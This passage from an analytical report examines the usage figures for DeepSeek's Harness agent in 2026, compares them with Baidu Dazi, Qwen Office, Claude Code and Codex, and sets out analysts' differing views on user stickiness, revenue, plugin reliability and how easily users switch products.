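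Baidu Dazi's users averaged 4.7 uses a month and Qwen Office's averaged 5.2. Users can't have been active on more days than that on average, so the September user figures imply at most about 1.5 million daily users for Dazi and 1.4 million for Qwen Office. The real numbers were probably lower, because people often use a program several times a day. So neither product is likely to have had more daily users in September than Harness had in November.

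But Qwen Office's monthly users rose almost sixfold from September to October. Even if each October user was active on only one day, Qwen Office averaged about 1.5 million daily users that month. Part of the increase may come from the way QuestMobile counted. The October figures combine several types of device, and Zhang does not specify whether the September figures do. If QuestMobile counted some people twice, on their phone and on their computer, the real number of users was lower.

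The whole market was growing quickly. QuestMobile counted 193 million monthly users of AI office products in October, 84.4% more than in July, which implies about 105 million in July (叶, 2026, *QuestMobile：AI办公应用规模三个月增长84.4%*). For July, *AI办公桌面端月活超3000万，WorkBuddy与百度搭子包揽总榜前二* (齐鲁晚报, 2026) reported only about 30 million on desktop computers in China, and Xsignal's August total and growth rate imply about 13 million. Differences in which products and devices the trackers include could explain much of this eightfold range. Combining their figures into a single ranking would be unwise.

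DeepSeek counts Harness users on the official API, wherever they live, while the trackers estimate how many people in China use an application.

There seem to be no official daily user counts for OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code from early November to compare with DeepSeek's. OpenRouter's application ranking is a poor substitute because it leaves out people who use these products through OpenAI's or Anthropic's own services. Claude Code ranked second in the week ending October 18, with 9.92 trillion tokens, and Codex ranked fifth in the week ending November 15. Both ranked above Harness, but the ranking also leaves out people who use Harness through DeepSeek's official API, so its lower rank doesn't mean that it has fewer users overall.

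Harness is much smaller than DeepSeek's chat app. TechNode (2026) reported QuestMobile's estimate that the app had 130 million monthly users in May. Even if each of them had opened it on only one day that month, the app would have averaged 4.2 million daily users.

### How analysts interpret the growth

Tian Feng of the Fast Think Institute told Zhang that China's AI applications now combine high use with "strong user stickiness", meaning that users keep coming back. The token figures support the claim of high use, but DeepSeek has not published retention figures to support the claim about stickiness. Other experts in the article were more careful. They expected that if DeepSeek can keep its core users, it will compete with OpenAI and Anthropic on the breadth of its ecosystem, and less on price.

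High token use does not mean high revenue. OpenRouter reports that models whose developers release them for others to run, such as DeepSeek's, handled 73% of its tokens in the week of November 9. Closed models earned nearly three-quarters of the money spent on the service. OpenRouter also warns that it "isn't the whole market". DoNews also distinguishes use from ability, because V4.1-Flash-1017 led OpenRouter's usage ranking but scored far below the best models on Artificial Analysis's index of model ability.

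Bloomberg, quoted by Zhang, interprets DeepSeek as wanting to challenge OpenAI and Anthropic through the range of applications built on its technology as well as through performance and cost. The 35,000 plugins fit this strategy, but their quality is uncertain. According to developers' reports collected by Enterprise DNA in August, only 41 of 260 integrations worked. One developer called Harness "a breadboard", a board engineers use to try out electronic circuits. Enterprise DNA advised companies to test costs and reliability on a small task before relying on the program.

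Analysts also disagree about how easily users will leave. i-SCOOP argues that a harness is much harder to replace than a model, because it controls how an agent works and what it remembers. DoNews argues that developers can switch very easily, because many agent tools are alike and a small update or a temporary discount can win people over. In OpenRouter's ranking, traffic from OpenClaw, another general-purpose agent, fell by 46% in the week ending November 15, which gives some support to DoNews's view. But OpenRouter is designed to make switching models easy, and people who sign in to the Harness desktop version with a DeepSeek account may be less likely to leave.
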